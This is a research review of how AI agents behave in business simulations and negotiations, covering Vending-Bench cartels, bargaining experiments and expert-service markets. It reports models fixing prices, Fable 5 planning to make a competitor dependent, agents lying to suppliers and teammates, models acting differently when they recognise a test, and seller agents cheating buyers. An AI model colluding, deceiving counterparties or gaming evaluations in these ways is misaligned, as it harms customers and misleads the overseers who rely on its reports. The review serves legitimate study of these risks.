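Before the June round, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less often than earlier Claude models. When it declined, it did so to avoid the consequences and not for ethical reasons, so it might collude more readily if detection seemed unlikely. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a bolder plan, in which Fable 5 would supply a competitor until it became dependent, then dictate its prices. In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

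According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games in July. In the September round, its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Findings about how a model treats its rivals can therefore be out of date within two months.

Refusing to collude did not obviously cost the September models money. They finished with an average of about $8,900 each, compared with about $5,900 in July, although newer models may just be better at business.

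It did not make them honest either. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. By this standard, all three lied to suppliers. In a game without competitors, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had already refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. Grok 4.7 also lied to its rivals. An agent that refuses to fix prices with its competitors can still exploit the people it buys from.

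### Who pays for the cooperation

The partners in a price cartel cooperate at their customers' expense. If competition would have lowered the price of a bottle to $1.80, an agreed price of $2.15 costs each buyer another 35 cents. A stable cartel would score highest on a test that counted every kept agreement as good behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues warn about this risk in their own work, since rules that help agents cooperate could also help them collude.

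Sol's betrayal helped customers slightly by making drinks a cent cheaper. Opus 5.5 never agreed to fix prices, so it could offer them the same benefit without deceiving anyone. In the game between sellers, defecting from a cartel and refusing to join one both count as failing to cooperate, but only defecting breaks a promise. Tests of business agents should therefore record whether an agent keeps its word separately from whether its agreements harm others.

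### Instructions and the awareness of being tested

The one-shot games and the vending simulation provide limited evidence about the models' character, because in both the models were told to earn as much as they could. Other instructions can produce other behaviour. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, for example, how exploitative the Kimi K2 agents were depended on whether their prompts forbade or encouraged deception. The results are still relevant to deployment, since many firms will tell their agents to maximise profit and may forget to add limits.

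Models may also behave differently when they realise they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, describes an Andon Labs test in which Claude Fable 5.2 ran a simulated vending machine alone. The model recognised the simulation and recalled from the published paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it took customers' complaints for test questions.

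Fable 5.2 was partly right to be suspicious, because the simulation includes dishonest suppliers and others that go bankrupt. But an agent can evidently be too suspicious even when nobody is exploiting it. Fable 5.2's suspicion seems to have hurt its business. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and finished in 12th place.

Awareness of being tested could bias the results in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, or badly because it thinks nobody will get hurt. TechFeed reports that Petersson, who co-created Vending-Bench, rejects the argument, sometimes made, that the second possibility makes the cartels less worrying. People can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell simulations from real operations.

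The type of test matters too. Days before the July results appeared, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, but it had measured this in standard audits, not in competition with other agents for money. The agents in the Arena also knew their rivals were AI systems and might have treated people differently.

Tewolde and colleagues found that the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma and suspect that this is partly because the game appears so often in their training text. A model that recognises a simple game may reproduce a textbook strategy that it would not use in a real negotiation.

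### A test that could settle the question

Evidence suggests that recent models are quick to defect in a single meeting if their instructions are selfish, and that they are fairly good at reciprocating in repeated play. It does not show whether they are too trusting, because most experiments have matched models with one another and few with a co-player designed to exploit them. Piche and colleagues trained such a co-player, and it persuaded GPT-OSS-120B that scissors beat rock.

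A better test would use a separate standard for each mistake. An agent is too trusting if a co-player can earn more than 2 points a round from it by sometimes defecting, since steady cooperation would earn the co-player 2. Unconditional cooperators are too trusting by this standard, but tit for tat is not. An agent is too quick to defect if it defects first against a conditional cooperator when δ is high enough that cooperating would earn it more than defecting.

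Researchers could run each model against both kinds of co-player, with δ above and below 1/2, and vary the instructions from maximising profit to seeking a fair deal. They should disguise the game as an unfamiliar business story so that the model cannot simply recall the textbook answer. In some matches, the co-player should be able to send messages, because an agent that responds sensibly to moves may still believe a lie. Researchers could also test a version in which the agents' cooperation harms customers, where the best result would be a refusal to collude.

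Such a test would need many more matches than researchers usually run. They would need over 400 matches with each model under each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that defects first in 5% of matches from one that does so in 10%. Tewolde and colleagues repeated each pairing of models three times and relied on combined results, and Andon Labs based its September findings about competition on four games. That is enough to identify a model that nearly always defects or colludes, but not one that betrays a good partner once in twenty deals.

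## Does the better-informed or more capable agent win?

An agent can exploit a co-player in a negotiation without breaking any promise, by keeping most of the surplus. It might manage this because it knows more or bargains better. In experiments with language models, the stronger model usually gets the better price. Knowing more has helped much less than economic theory predicts, and in two experiments it left the informed agent worse off.

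### What bargaining theory predicts

Suppose a buyer's agent will pay up to $2 for a bag of rice and a seller's agent will accept no less than $1, so they have a surplus of $1 to divide. If each knows the other's limit, the usual benchmark is a price of $1.50, which splits the surplus equally. Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution, the price p that maximises the product of the two gains, (2 − p)(p − 1).

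Suppose the seller's limit is $1 and the buyer's is $2. If the seller makes a single final offer and knows the buyer's limit, it asks for just under $2 and keeps almost all of the $1 gain from the trade. If it knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $1 and $2, the buyer accepts a price of p dollars with probability 2 − p. The seller's average gain is then (p − 1)(2 − p), which is highest at $1.50, so a buyer with a limit of $2 keeps 50 cents instead of almost nothing. If the buyer makes the final offer and knows the seller's limit, it offers just over $1 and keeps almost all of the gain.

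*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) traces the general prediction to William Samuelson, who showed in 1984 that when only one side has private information, that side can capture most of the surplus. In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry reached a similar conclusion for bargaining over many rounds, where the informed side can delay to signal a tough limit.

When both limits are private, some worthwhile deals fail. Suppose each limit could be anything from $0 to $3. Both agents name a price at the same time, and they trade halfway between the two prices if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. The buyer has a reason to understate its limit, and the seller has a reason to overstate its own. In one equilibrium, a buyer with limit v offers 2v/3 + 0.25 and a seller with limit c asks for 2c/3 + 0.75. With limits of $2 and $1, they name about $1.58 and $1.42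 and trade at $1.50. But if the buyer's limit were $1.60, it would offer only about $1.32, which is less than the seller's $1.42, so a deal worth 60 cents would fail.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if two sides cannot be sure in advance that a worthwhile deal exists, no voluntary scheme, even one with a mediator, can guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money. Conditional disclosure avoids this result only because agents can then prove their limits rather than just state them.

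### When the side that knew less took more

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested how five models bargain when they know different things. Two copies of the same model negotiated over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap, for up to six rounds. In each round, both sent a message and named a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. Both agents knew each other's price limits in some negotiations, neither did in others, and only one did in the rest. An agent that did not know the other's limit still knew the range it came from. Each model played 80 negotiations under each condition.

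The table shows the average percentage of the surplus that an uninformed agent took from an informed one, and what the same role earned when both sides knew everything. Failed deals count as zero.

| Model | Uninformed buyer | Buyer, both informed | Uninformed seller | Seller, both informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 70 | 52 | 68 | 48 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 69 | 56 | 64 | 44 |
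| **GPT-5.2** | 66 | 53 | 62 | 46 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 59 | 50 | 67 | 50 |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 58 | 56 | 64 | 43 |

With every model, the side that knew less took more than half of the surplus, whichever role it played. Theory predicts the opposite.

The agents reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time. This does not contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because the buyer's limit always came from a range above the seller's, so a worthwhile deal always existed. For rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a fixed price of $2.10 would have been acceptable to every buyer and seller.

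The opening offers explain much of the reversal. With prices rescaled so that the seller's limit is $1 and the buyer's is $2, an uninformed seller opened at about $2.46 on average, well above the buyer's limit, while an informed seller opened at about $1.82. An uninformed buyer opened at about 71 cents and an informed one at about $1.20. Around two thirds of the uninformed agents' opening offers were beyond the co-player's limit, compared with 5 to 7% when both agents were fully informed. The uninformed agents then made larger concessions than fully informed pairs did, but their opening offers were so extreme that they still finished ahead.

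Informed agents opened a little more softly than agents in fully informed pairs and conceded more, although they could have held firm because they knew their co-player would have to concede a lot. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that knowing that a good deal exists makes a model settle for it. They relate the uninformed side's position to Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness can be a strength in bargaining. An agent that does not know its demand is impossible will make it anyway, which works like a commitment.

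Persuasive messages were a smaller part of the explanation. When the researchers removed the messages between copies of GPT-5.2, the uninformed buyer lost about half its advantage, but the uninformed seller's advantage hardly changed.

### Misleading messages that earned nothing

The informed agents tried to mislead. In one negotiation, a Sonnet 4.6 seller whose lowest acceptable price was $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. GPT-5.2 rated the honesty of every conversation on a scale of 0 (outright lies), 1 (misleading but technically true), 2 (withholding information without lying) and up to 4 (helpful even against one's own interest). Informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and role. Opus 4.7 was the least honest overall.

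A second scale measured credulity, from 0 for ignoring the co-player's claims to 4 for trusting them completely. Uninformed agents averaged between 2.25 and 2.69, so they were slightly too trusting. Yet misleading a trusting co-player did not help the informed agent get a better price, whether it was selling or buying. What an agent says about its limit seems to be separate from how firmly it bargains.

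The prices do not depend on any judge, but the honesty scores do, and they are more reliable as a ranking than as absolute values. A second judge model, GLM 5.2, ranked 16 sets of negotiations by honesty in almost the same order as the first. Its credulity scores differed, with uninformed buyers slightly below the midpoint for three of the five models. One of the researchers also rated 20 negotiations by hand and gave lower scores than either judge model.

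### What training for profit changed

Training may teach an agent to use information that it previously could not. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and rewarded it for its share of the surplus. They trained it as an informed buyer against an untrained seller, as an informed seller against an untrained buyer, and in both roles against itself.

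Both agents became less honest with training, although deception was not part of the reward. The trained buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35 points. The trained seller raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72 points.

With the more aggressive method, the average price was slightly above what the buyer was willing to pay. The untrained buyers would have done better to walk away, so this was exploitation in the strict sense. But the seller's demands also caused more negotiations to fail, lowering its deal rate by 28 percentage points and cancelling out much of its gain.

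The buyer and seller learned different methods. The trained buyer relied on its messages, and removing them nearly eliminated the aggressive method's effect on its price. The seller trained in the same way relied on extreme offers, but it needed messages to get them accepted. With a better-informed buyer, it closed 63% of deals with messages and only 2.5% without them.

After both sides were trained together, the model favoured whichever role it was playing, more strongly as a seller, instead of reaching a fair compromise. It also closed fewer deals than before. In one condition, the two sides' combined share of the available surplus fell from 90% to 83%.

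These results suggest that the advantage of knowing less comes from how current models behave and is not a general rule. Qwen3-8B did not show this pattern even before training. A firm that trains its agent on profit could remove the pattern from other models too, but this could also make the agent less honest.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Knowing a co-player's priorities could be more useful than knowing its price limit, because it shows an agent which concessions would give up little and help the co-player a lot. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, model, warranty and delivery. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of what mattered to the other. The researchers scored each agent's outcome from 0, which was no better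 than walking away, to 1, its ideal contract.

The informed seller did worse, with an average score of 0.40 compared with 0.45 when neither side had a list, while the uninformed buyer's score rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The two sides also failed to agree more often, in 22% of negotiations instead of 13%. An informed buyer gained only 0.016, about the size of the margin of error.

The informed agents had understood the lists, and by the middle of the negotiation they usually named the co-player's main priorities correctly in their reasoning. But sellers used this knowledge mostly to give buyers what they wanted, and did not ask for enough in return. For example, a seller that gave up its preferred car model got almost the same price as one that kept it. The final price depended far more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either agent cared about price.

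Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something they wanted in return for each concession. Agreements did not become more efficient, and the share of negotiations that failed among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%. Each proposal looked sensible by itself, but the agents did not build on one another's offers.

Sharing information raised the two sides' combined score from 1.10 to 1.15 when both had a list, but the buyer received all of the gain. A seller might therefore do better to keep its agent ignorant of the buyer's priorities, at least with this model.

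### A supplier that used what it knew

The best evidence for the theory comes from a much smaller experiment. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a supplier's agent and a purchaser's agent negotiate for up to ten rounds, with the supplier always speaking first. The supplier's cost and the purchaser's limit were 40 and 120 in one version and 70 and 150 in the other, so the surplus was 80 in both.

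The researchers gave the supplier more information in stages. At first it knew only its own cost. It then received a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry, then confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, and finally the purchaser's limit.

With all this information, the supplier took up to 56% of the surplus in the first version and 68% in the second. These shares correspond to prices of about 85 and 124, whereas an equal split would give 80 and 110. The first result is nearly equal, and the second is similar to what uninformed sellers earned in *Used Car Salesbots?*.

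Partial information had inconsistent effects. The vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share in one version and raised it in the other. In the second version, when the supplier knew that the purchaser was desperate but not what it could pay, the two almost never reached a deal. Knowing about the desperation probably emboldened the supplier to demand a high price, but it didn't know how high it could go.

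Chance could explain why information helped this supplier but not the informed agents in the other experiments, since Huang and colleagues ran each condition only three times. If an agent's share typically varies by 20 percentage points between negotiations, an average over three negotiations has a margin of error of about 23 points, compared with about 4 points for 80. With only three negotiations, a share of 56% would then be indistinguishable from an equal split.

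The order of the offers may also matter. Huang's supplier could use what it knew to open with a high price before the purchaser named one, and Cosentino and colleagues found that the first price strongly influences the final one. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, both agents named a price at the same time, so the informed agent could not set the starting point alone. The uninformed agent also knew the range of the other agent's possible limits and could aim for the favourable end. Huang and colleagues do not describe such a range for their purchaser.

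Finally, besides a number, the supplier knew that its purchaser was in a hurry and had no alternative, which gave it an obvious reason to hold out. The informed agents in the other experiments knew what their co-player could accept or wanted, but had no sign that the co-player was desperate. In earlier work that Cosentino and colleagues cite, language models exploited private information when they bargained over price alone. So models can probably use an advantage when the situation makes it clear how, but they do not do so reliably.

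### False reports inside a team

Private information can also be valuable within a team, if its members can gain at each other's expense. Huang and colleagues tested this with two agents that controlled exploration drones. In each round, a coordinator chose four cells of a map, each worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. It gave the true values to the first agent, which had to pass them on to the second. The second agent then chose a cell, and the first chose from the other three. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

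The first agent gave false values in 72 of its 128 reports (56%), and it did so in all eight runs. Most often, it reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. In the first round of one run, it lied, describing a cell worth 2 as worthless and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. The second agent took the cell worth 1, which left the cell worth 2 for the first agent.

The team lost nothing in that round, because the two agents together collected 3 points, the most they could have got. Honest reports would only have swapped which agent got 2 points and which got 1, so someone monitoring only the team's score would not have noticed the dishonesty. Instructing the agent to pursue its own score whenever the team's was secure practically invited dishonest reports. The same opportunity exists wherever one agent is another's only source of information, including when an expert seller diagnoses the fault it offers to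 repair.

Agents with fully aligned goals behave differently. In *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025), two agents had to match shapes and colours to positions. One could see only the positions and shapes, and the other only the shapes and colours, so neither could solve the puzzle alone. GPT-5 and Claude 4 solved all 30 puzzles at every size tested, from 3 to 20 pieces, usually by telling each other everything in the first two turns.

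Weaker models failed even though they had nothing to gain by hiding information. Without feedback, GPT-4o solved 43% of the five-piece puzzles, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 solved none. Many models passed on one fact at a time, and the weakest tended to ignore their partner's messages. Claude 3.5 did worse with more feedback, solving 83% when it learned whether each side had finished and 37% when it also learned which positions were wrong on each side.

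An agent that leaves something out may be hiding it or may communicate badly. Huang and colleagues could tell which by repeating their experiment without instructing the agent to maximise its own score. If false reports became rare, selfish incentives would be the cause. If they remained common, better incentives would not be enough to fix them.

### When one side has the stronger model

Capability has a clearer effect than information. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded for them in an office marketplace without checking back. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents agreed on 186 trades worth just over $4,000.

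Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Each person's interview was the same in every version, so a difference in results reflects the model and not the information it had about the person.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12, so these differences are substantial. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. One Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same person for $38.

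The people represented by the weaker model, Haiku, hardly noticed the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. People see the deal their agent made but not the better one it could have made, so they have little reason to complain or change models.

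Instructions mattered less. People who asked for aggressive bargaining did not sell more items or pay less. Their items sold for about $6 more, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. Tone can still matter. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents achieved better outcomes in MIT's international AI Negotiation Competition.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, had employees in six offices trade books through Claude agents. The model again affected the results more than the instructions did, but the agents fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent correctly predicted which of two books its principal would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent's knowledge of its own principal may therefore matter more than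 its knowledge of its co-player.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured capability with a wider range of models. Nine models traded electronics, vehicles and property, each acting as both buyer and seller against all the others. Both sides always knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget.

When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, negotiated with itself, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. Against three weaker sellers it got 11 to 17%, while those models got only 3 to 5% when they bought from it. The average payments are less informative than these percentages because the property pushed them above $1 million.

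If an item retails at $100 and costs the seller $80, a 6.1% discount leaves the seller a profit of about $14, while the 17.35% discount that GPT-3.5 gave leaves less than $3. The choice of model mattered more for sellers than for buyers. Changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, while changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller moved it by only 2.6.

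Some of the weaker models' losses came from their own mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6%, compared with at most 3% for DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's newer ones. Some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions to avoid doing so. Sellers then based their offers on that figure, and a few buyers paid more than the retail price. Revealing a budget can therefore cost a buyer money even if models do not exploit information consistently.

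Buyers also bargained less when they had more money to spend. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the most generous budgets than at the tightest, even though sellers did not know the budget unless the buyer revealed it. Like the informed agents in *Used Car Salesbots?*, these buyers tended to take a deal they could see was acceptable instead of looking for a better one. A principal could reduce this risk by giving its buying agent a target price below the real limit.

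The models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment are now old, and the gap between today's leading models may be smaller. On 5 December 2026, Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, calling it some of the clearest evidence yet on who wins and why. The announcement did not name the models or the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), so it does not show whether the gap has closed.

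### When one agent has more power

An agent may also come out ahead because the rules favour it. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Each agent could take up to $30 a round. Whatever remained then doubled, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 was left. The agents could therefore take $60 a round, or $15 each, without shrinking the pool.

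Three other versions gave one agent an advantage. In the first, a "boss" saw what the other three had taken before it chose, but had the same $30 limit. In the second, a "king" also chose last and could take everything left. In the third, only the king knew the size of the pool, and it could lie about it to the others. For six of the eleven models, the table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

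| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King that can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| **GPT-5** | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **o3** | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **o4-mini** | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal agents, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king that could lie. The boss had more information and the last move but no right to take more, and these advantages were enough to make some groups collapse. The king had unlimited power, and the king that could lie also controlled information. With only five runs per model and version, the ranking of individual models is uncertain, but the overall pattern is strong.

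The powerful agent often harmed itself too. In each round, an agent's payoff was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remained in the pool. If all four agents took $15, each would earn 5 + 15 = 20 a round, or 240 over the game. If the other three took $15 each in the first round and a king took the remaining $75, the king would earn 25 and the game would end. The GPT-4o-mini kings did roughly this, and their groups earned a total of 42 on average, compared with 1,032 among equal agents.

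Poor reasoning does not explain this. When Borah asked six models to choose between taking everything now and a sustainable plan that would earn more in the long run, each chose correctly at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o-mini also calculated the sustainable amount correctly in every test, but its groups collapsed almost immediately when it played the king. GPT-5 kings ruined every group, while GPT-4o kings preserved theirs unless they could lie. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily safer to put in charge, and a powerful agent, like an informed one, can fail to profit from its position.

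### Varying knowledge and ability together

Among these studies, only the training experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues varied information and bargaining ability together. The researchers tested each trained agent against an untrained one and changed which side knew the other's limit. The trained seller raised the price almost as much when it did not know the buyer's limit as when it did. The trained buyer moved the price more than twice as far when it knew the seller's limit, but it had also trained under that condition.

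Cosentino and colleagues varied what the agents knew, but both agents were versions of one small model, so the results may not carry over to two different models. Anthropic matched different models, as did Zhu and colleagues, but neither study varied what each model knew about its co-player. We therefore don't know whether a leading model would use an information advantage better than a weaker one, or whether it would still beat a weaker model that knew the leading model's limit.

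Researchers could test strong and weak models in all four combinations of role and strength, and vary which agent knows the other's limit in each. Some negotiations should use simultaneous offers and others alternating offers, with each side opening half the time, to check how much of Huang's result depended on the supplier speaking first. The ranges of possible limits should sometimes overlap, so that agents cannot assume a worthwhile deal exists. Failed deals should count as zero, because an agent that demands too much may get good prices but few sales.

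The most useful experimental condition to add would be instructing the informed agent to open near its co-player's limit and concede slowly. If that won it most of the surplus, current models would lack only the right tactic, which any operator could add in a sentence. If the instruction failed but training for profit worked, firms that can afford the training would have the advantage. Either way, a principal would have good reason to keep its limit secret, even from co-players that cannot yet exploit it.

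## Do rules or dispositions do more to prevent abuse?

An agent can protect itself from a hard bargainer by keeping its price limit secret, but this doesn't help against a seller that delivers less than it promised. Preventing that kind of abuse takes either rules that make cheating unprofitable or sellers disposed not to cheat. The results of two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on which matters more. In one, contracts and mediators led selfish models to cooperate most of the time. In the other, reputation did little to restrain dishonest sellers, while telling sellers to care about fairness almost ended the worst fraud.

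### Selfish models under different rules

Tewolde and colleagues tested four kinds of rule in an experiment with over 50,000 interactions: repeated play with the same co-player, reputation systems, mediators and contracts. They used the same six models and four games as in their baseline without rules, and again told every model to maximise its own points. One version of the reputation system showed agents their new partner's last three rounds, and a fuller version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners.

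The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| **Repeated play** | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| **Reputation, simple records** | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
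| **Reputation, fuller records** | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| **Mediator** | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| **Contract** | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Cooperation fell sharply when co-players changed, even though records showed past behaviour. One possible reason is that a simple record can make an honest agent look like a cheat. If an honest agent meets a known defector in one round out of six and defects against it, its last three rounds will include at least one justified defection about 42% of the time. Fuller records should help partners recognise that such defections were justified, but the models did even worse with them.

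The models also did worse when the future was longer, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. In the prisoner's dilemma with simple records, they achieved 54% of the possible gain at δ = 0.7, 41% at 0.8 and 32% at 0.9.

Contracts and mediators did better even though the agents had to design them, since one good proposal was often enough. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as profitable as defecting, whatever the others did. The trust game was harder. For every model except Claude, only half to two thirds of the proposals did this.

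A rule helps only agents that use it properly. With a mediator available, Claude and both versions of Gemini achieved 85 to 87% of the possible gain, but GPT-4o achieved 24%, partly because it often failed to delegate to the mediator.

When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a shift towards the highest-earning models, the gain fell from 7% to 2% without rules but rose to at least 99% with repeated play, mediators or contracts. They could not run this test for reputation. Under those three rules, an owner who cares only about profit would tend to choose a model that cooperates. However, all six models were general-purpose, and nobody had trained them to find loopholes.

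### A market where buyers cannot judge what they need

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies a market for expert services, such as medical treatment or legal advice, in which the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer does not. Four GPT-5.1 sellers compete for four GPT-5.1 buyers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one. A small treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while a big treatment costs 6 and solves both kinds. A buyer gets 10 if the treatment solves the problem and nothing if it doesn't, and pays the seller either way. A buyer that stays out of the market gets 1.6.

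Each seller posts one price for each treatment before the buyers choose, and learns what a buyer needs without error. It can cheat in three ways:

- **Under-treatment** means giving a small treatment for a big problem.
- **Over-treatment** means giving a big treatment for a small problem.
- **Overcharging** means giving a small treatment and charging for a big one.

An honest seller creates a total gain of 6 per buyer on average, since a solution is worth 10 and costs an average of 4. If every buyer gets the small treatment, half the problems remain unsolved and the gain falls to 3.

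Erlei and Meub compared three markets. The first had no rules. The second had verifiability, which means buyers could see which treatment they received and sellers had to charge the matching price. The third had liability, which means sellers had to solve the buyer's problem. They also varied the sellers' instructions. Some sellers were given no goal, while others were told to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the two sides' total payoff.

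When the market lasted only one round, liability was the only rule that brought in every buyer regardless of how the sellers were instructed. Without rules, buyers dealt only with sellers that maximised the total payoff, and those sellers charged very little.

Under verifiability, buyers seem to have judged sellers by their prices and not by their incentives. Sellers with no stated goal charged about 4 for a small treatment and 7 for a big one, making a profit of 2 on the small and 1 on the big. This gave them a reason to give everyone the small treatment, which would leave a buyer with 5 − 4 = 1 on average, less than the 1.6 from staying out. Every buyer still went to them. No buyer went to the selfish sellers, who charged 5 and 9. They made a profit of 3 on either treatment, so they had no financial reason to choose the wrong one, although they did plan to cheat.

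Liability prevented under-treatment but did not divide the gains fairly. Selfish sellers charged about 8 for either treatment, leaving the buyer with 2 and the seller with an average of 4. The buyer was 0.4 better off than if it had stayed out, which was about 9% of the joint gain of 4.4.

Liability also succeeded partly because the simulation made it impossible for a liable seller to leave a problem unsolved. A real buyer would have to prove the fraud. A seller saves 4 by under-treating. If it has to pay compensation of 10 whenever a buyer proves the fraud, under-treating stops being profitable only when buyers can prove at least 40% of cases.

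### What changed over 16 rounds

In the longer version, the same sellers and buyers met for 16 rounds. Erlei and Meub left out liability and tested reputation by letting buyers recognise sellers they had used before, with no public record. The table shows the market's gain over staying out as a percentage of the maximum possible gain. The last row shows results for people from a 2011 experiment by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter.

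| Sellers' goal | No rule | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None stated** | 47 | 78 | 9 | 50 |
| **Own payoff** | 50 | 19 | 20 | 35 |
| **Fairness** | 89 | 85 | 75 | 83 |
| **Total payoff** | 87 | 85 | 95 | 84 |
| **Human sellers** | 13 | 14 | 34 | 46 |

The sellers' instructions had a much more consistent effect than reputation or verifiability. Reputation helped when sellers had no stated goal but did harm when they were selfish. Verifiability helped people but usually made the AI markets worse. Without any rule, selfish AI sellers under-treated every buyer with a big problem, compared with 2% for AI sellers told to be fair and 73% for human sellers.

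The buyers did little to discipline sellers. In the market with selfish sellers and reputation, the four buyers earned a total of $55 over 16 rounds, but could have had $102 by staying out. They kept returning because prices had fallen. In each round, most of them also chose the same seller, whereas human buyers spread their purchases across more sellers.

Kind sellers often lost money by being honest. Without verifiability, sellers maximising the total payoff together lost an average of $60 over 16 rounds while their buyers gained $405, so no firm could run such an agent for long.

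### Seeing the abuse is not enough

The two experiments' results may differ because rules work when agents can see one another's actions and enforce the terms, but fail when the abuse is hidden. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, agents could see recent moves, whereas buyers in Erlei and Meub's experiment did not know what treatment they needed.

A third experiment partly supports this. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o agents traded goods whose quality buyers discovered only after paying. A seller earned 4 by honestly selling a high-quality item and 6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. When only reputation restrained them, all the sellers planned to cheat near the end, and 63% planned to return under a new identity.

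Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with a deposit of 8. A buyer could pay a fee of 1 to challenge the claim, and received the deposit if the claim was false. If q is the chance of a successful challenge, cheating on such a claim earns 6 − 8q on average, which is less than the 4 earned by honesty once q exceeds one in four. Counterfeit sales fell from an average of 45.8 to 14.0 per run, and both buyers and sellers earned more.

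But hidden abuse cannot be the whole explanation. In Erlei and Meub's market, a buyer whose problem remained unsolved could tell that it had been under-treated, because a big treatment always works. With reputation, the buyer could also tell which seller was responsible. The selfish sellers still under-treated every buyer with a big problem. Reputation also ranked last among the rules Tewolde and colleagues tested, although their agents could see what their partners had done.

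The difference seems to depend on who has to act. Contracts, mediators and liability take effect automatically. A deposit needs a challenge, but the buyer has a reason to make one because a successful challenge earns 7. Reputation works only if agents read a partner's record correctly and then refuse bad partners, which current models do poorly.

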